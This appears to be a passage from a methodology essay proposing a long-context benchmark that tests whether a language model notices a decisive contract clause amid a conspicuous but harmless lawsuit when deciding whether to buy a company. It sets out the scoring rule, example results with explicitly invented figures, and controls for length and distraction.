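LongBioBench does well in the table, but its questions specify what to find, so it doesn't test whether a model can recognize what matters. Liu and Liu's experiment comes closest to testing that, because the request gives no hint about the risk, but it lacks a correct answer to compare the model's judgment with. Its irrelevant paragraphs also weren't alarming, so they wouldn't fully expose a model that overreacts to anything that sounds bad. Known payoffs would provide a correct answer, and adding a harmless lawsuit to the text would help reveal overreaction.

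### A test item from the company's files

Suppose a tester writes a set of files about the company and asks, "Should we buy this company for 100?" The prompt explains that the price is fixed and that the buyer cares only about the average outcome. The files come in four versions:

| Version | Company's expected value | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 120 | Buy |
| Harmless lawsuit only | 115 | Buy |
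| Decisive clause only | 90 | Don't buy |
| Both facts | 85 | Don't buy |

Every version includes the largest customer's contract and states what that customer is worth and how likely it would be to leave if the contract allowed it. In two versions, the contract lets the customer leave if the company changes owners, and in the other two it doesn't. The two wordings are about the same length, and the company's other contracts contain similar clauses, so the decisive clause doesn't stand out.

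The lawsuit should be much more conspicuous. Letters about it take up the first few pages and use urgent language, but they make clear that it will cost only 5. In the versions without the lawsuit, routine letters of the same length replace them.

Each version has a short form of 2,000 tokens and a long form of 128,000. The long form contains the same documents plus records that don't affect the company's value. To separate the effect of length from the effect of competing documents, the tester could make one long form with unrelated records and another with more contracts.

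For each length, let $C$ be the share of companies for which adding the clause changes the model's decision from buying to not buying, and let $L$ be the same share for the lawsuit. The score is

$$C - L$$

A perfect model scores 100 points, because the clause always changes its decision and the lawsuit never does. A model that never buys scores 0, because its decision never changes. A model that refuses to buy whenever it sees bad news also scores 0, because the lawsuit changes its decision as often as the clause does.

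Here is how the results might look, using invented figures:

| Fact added to the files | Decision changed, short files | Decision changed, long files |
|---|---|---|
| Clause | 70% | 40% |
| Lawsuit | 15% | 15% |
| Score (clause minus lawsuit) | 55 points | 25 points |
| Both | 75% | 30% |

In this example, the score falls by 30 points in the long files because the model has become less responsive to the fact that matters. A general reluctance to change its decision wouldn't explain the drop, since the lawsuit changes the decision equally often at both lengths.

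The version with both facts shows whether the lawsuit distracts the model from the clause. The lawsuit makes the company worth even less, so adding it should never make a buyer more willing to go ahead. Yet in the long files, the model rejects the purchase in 40% of cases with the clause alone and only 30% with both facts. That would suggest the lawsuit is drawing attention away from the clause.

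The tester would then ask in a new conversation whether the largest customer can leave if the company changes hands. Suppose the model answers correctly for 95% of the long files with the clause. Since the clause changed its decision for only 40% of companies, for at least 55% the model could report the clause but didn't change its decision. The tester could also put all the relevant figures in one paragraph and ask whether to buy. If the model got that wrong, its problem would be with the calculation, not with noticing the clause.

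One company wouldn't be enough. With 100 companies, the 30-point fall would have a margin of error of about 16 points, assuming the results are independent. With 20 companies, the margin would be about 37 points, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

The companies should also differ in which fact is decisive. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect score by treating every change-of-ownership clause as serious and every lawsuit as minor. In some files, the customer who can leave should be worth only 10, so the risk of losing them reduces the company's expected value by 5. In others, the lawsuit should cost 50, enough to make the purchase a mistake. The score would then compare decisive facts with harmless ones, whatever their subject.

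The same files could test an open review, in which the model doesn't know that anyone is considering a purchase. The tester would ask for a one-page summary and give only that to a person deciding whether to buy at 100. If the summary left out the clause, the person would probably buy, and the tester could calculate the score from the person's decisions in the same way. Some of the files should mention that the owners are looking for a buyer, because the model otherwise couldn't know that a sale is likely.
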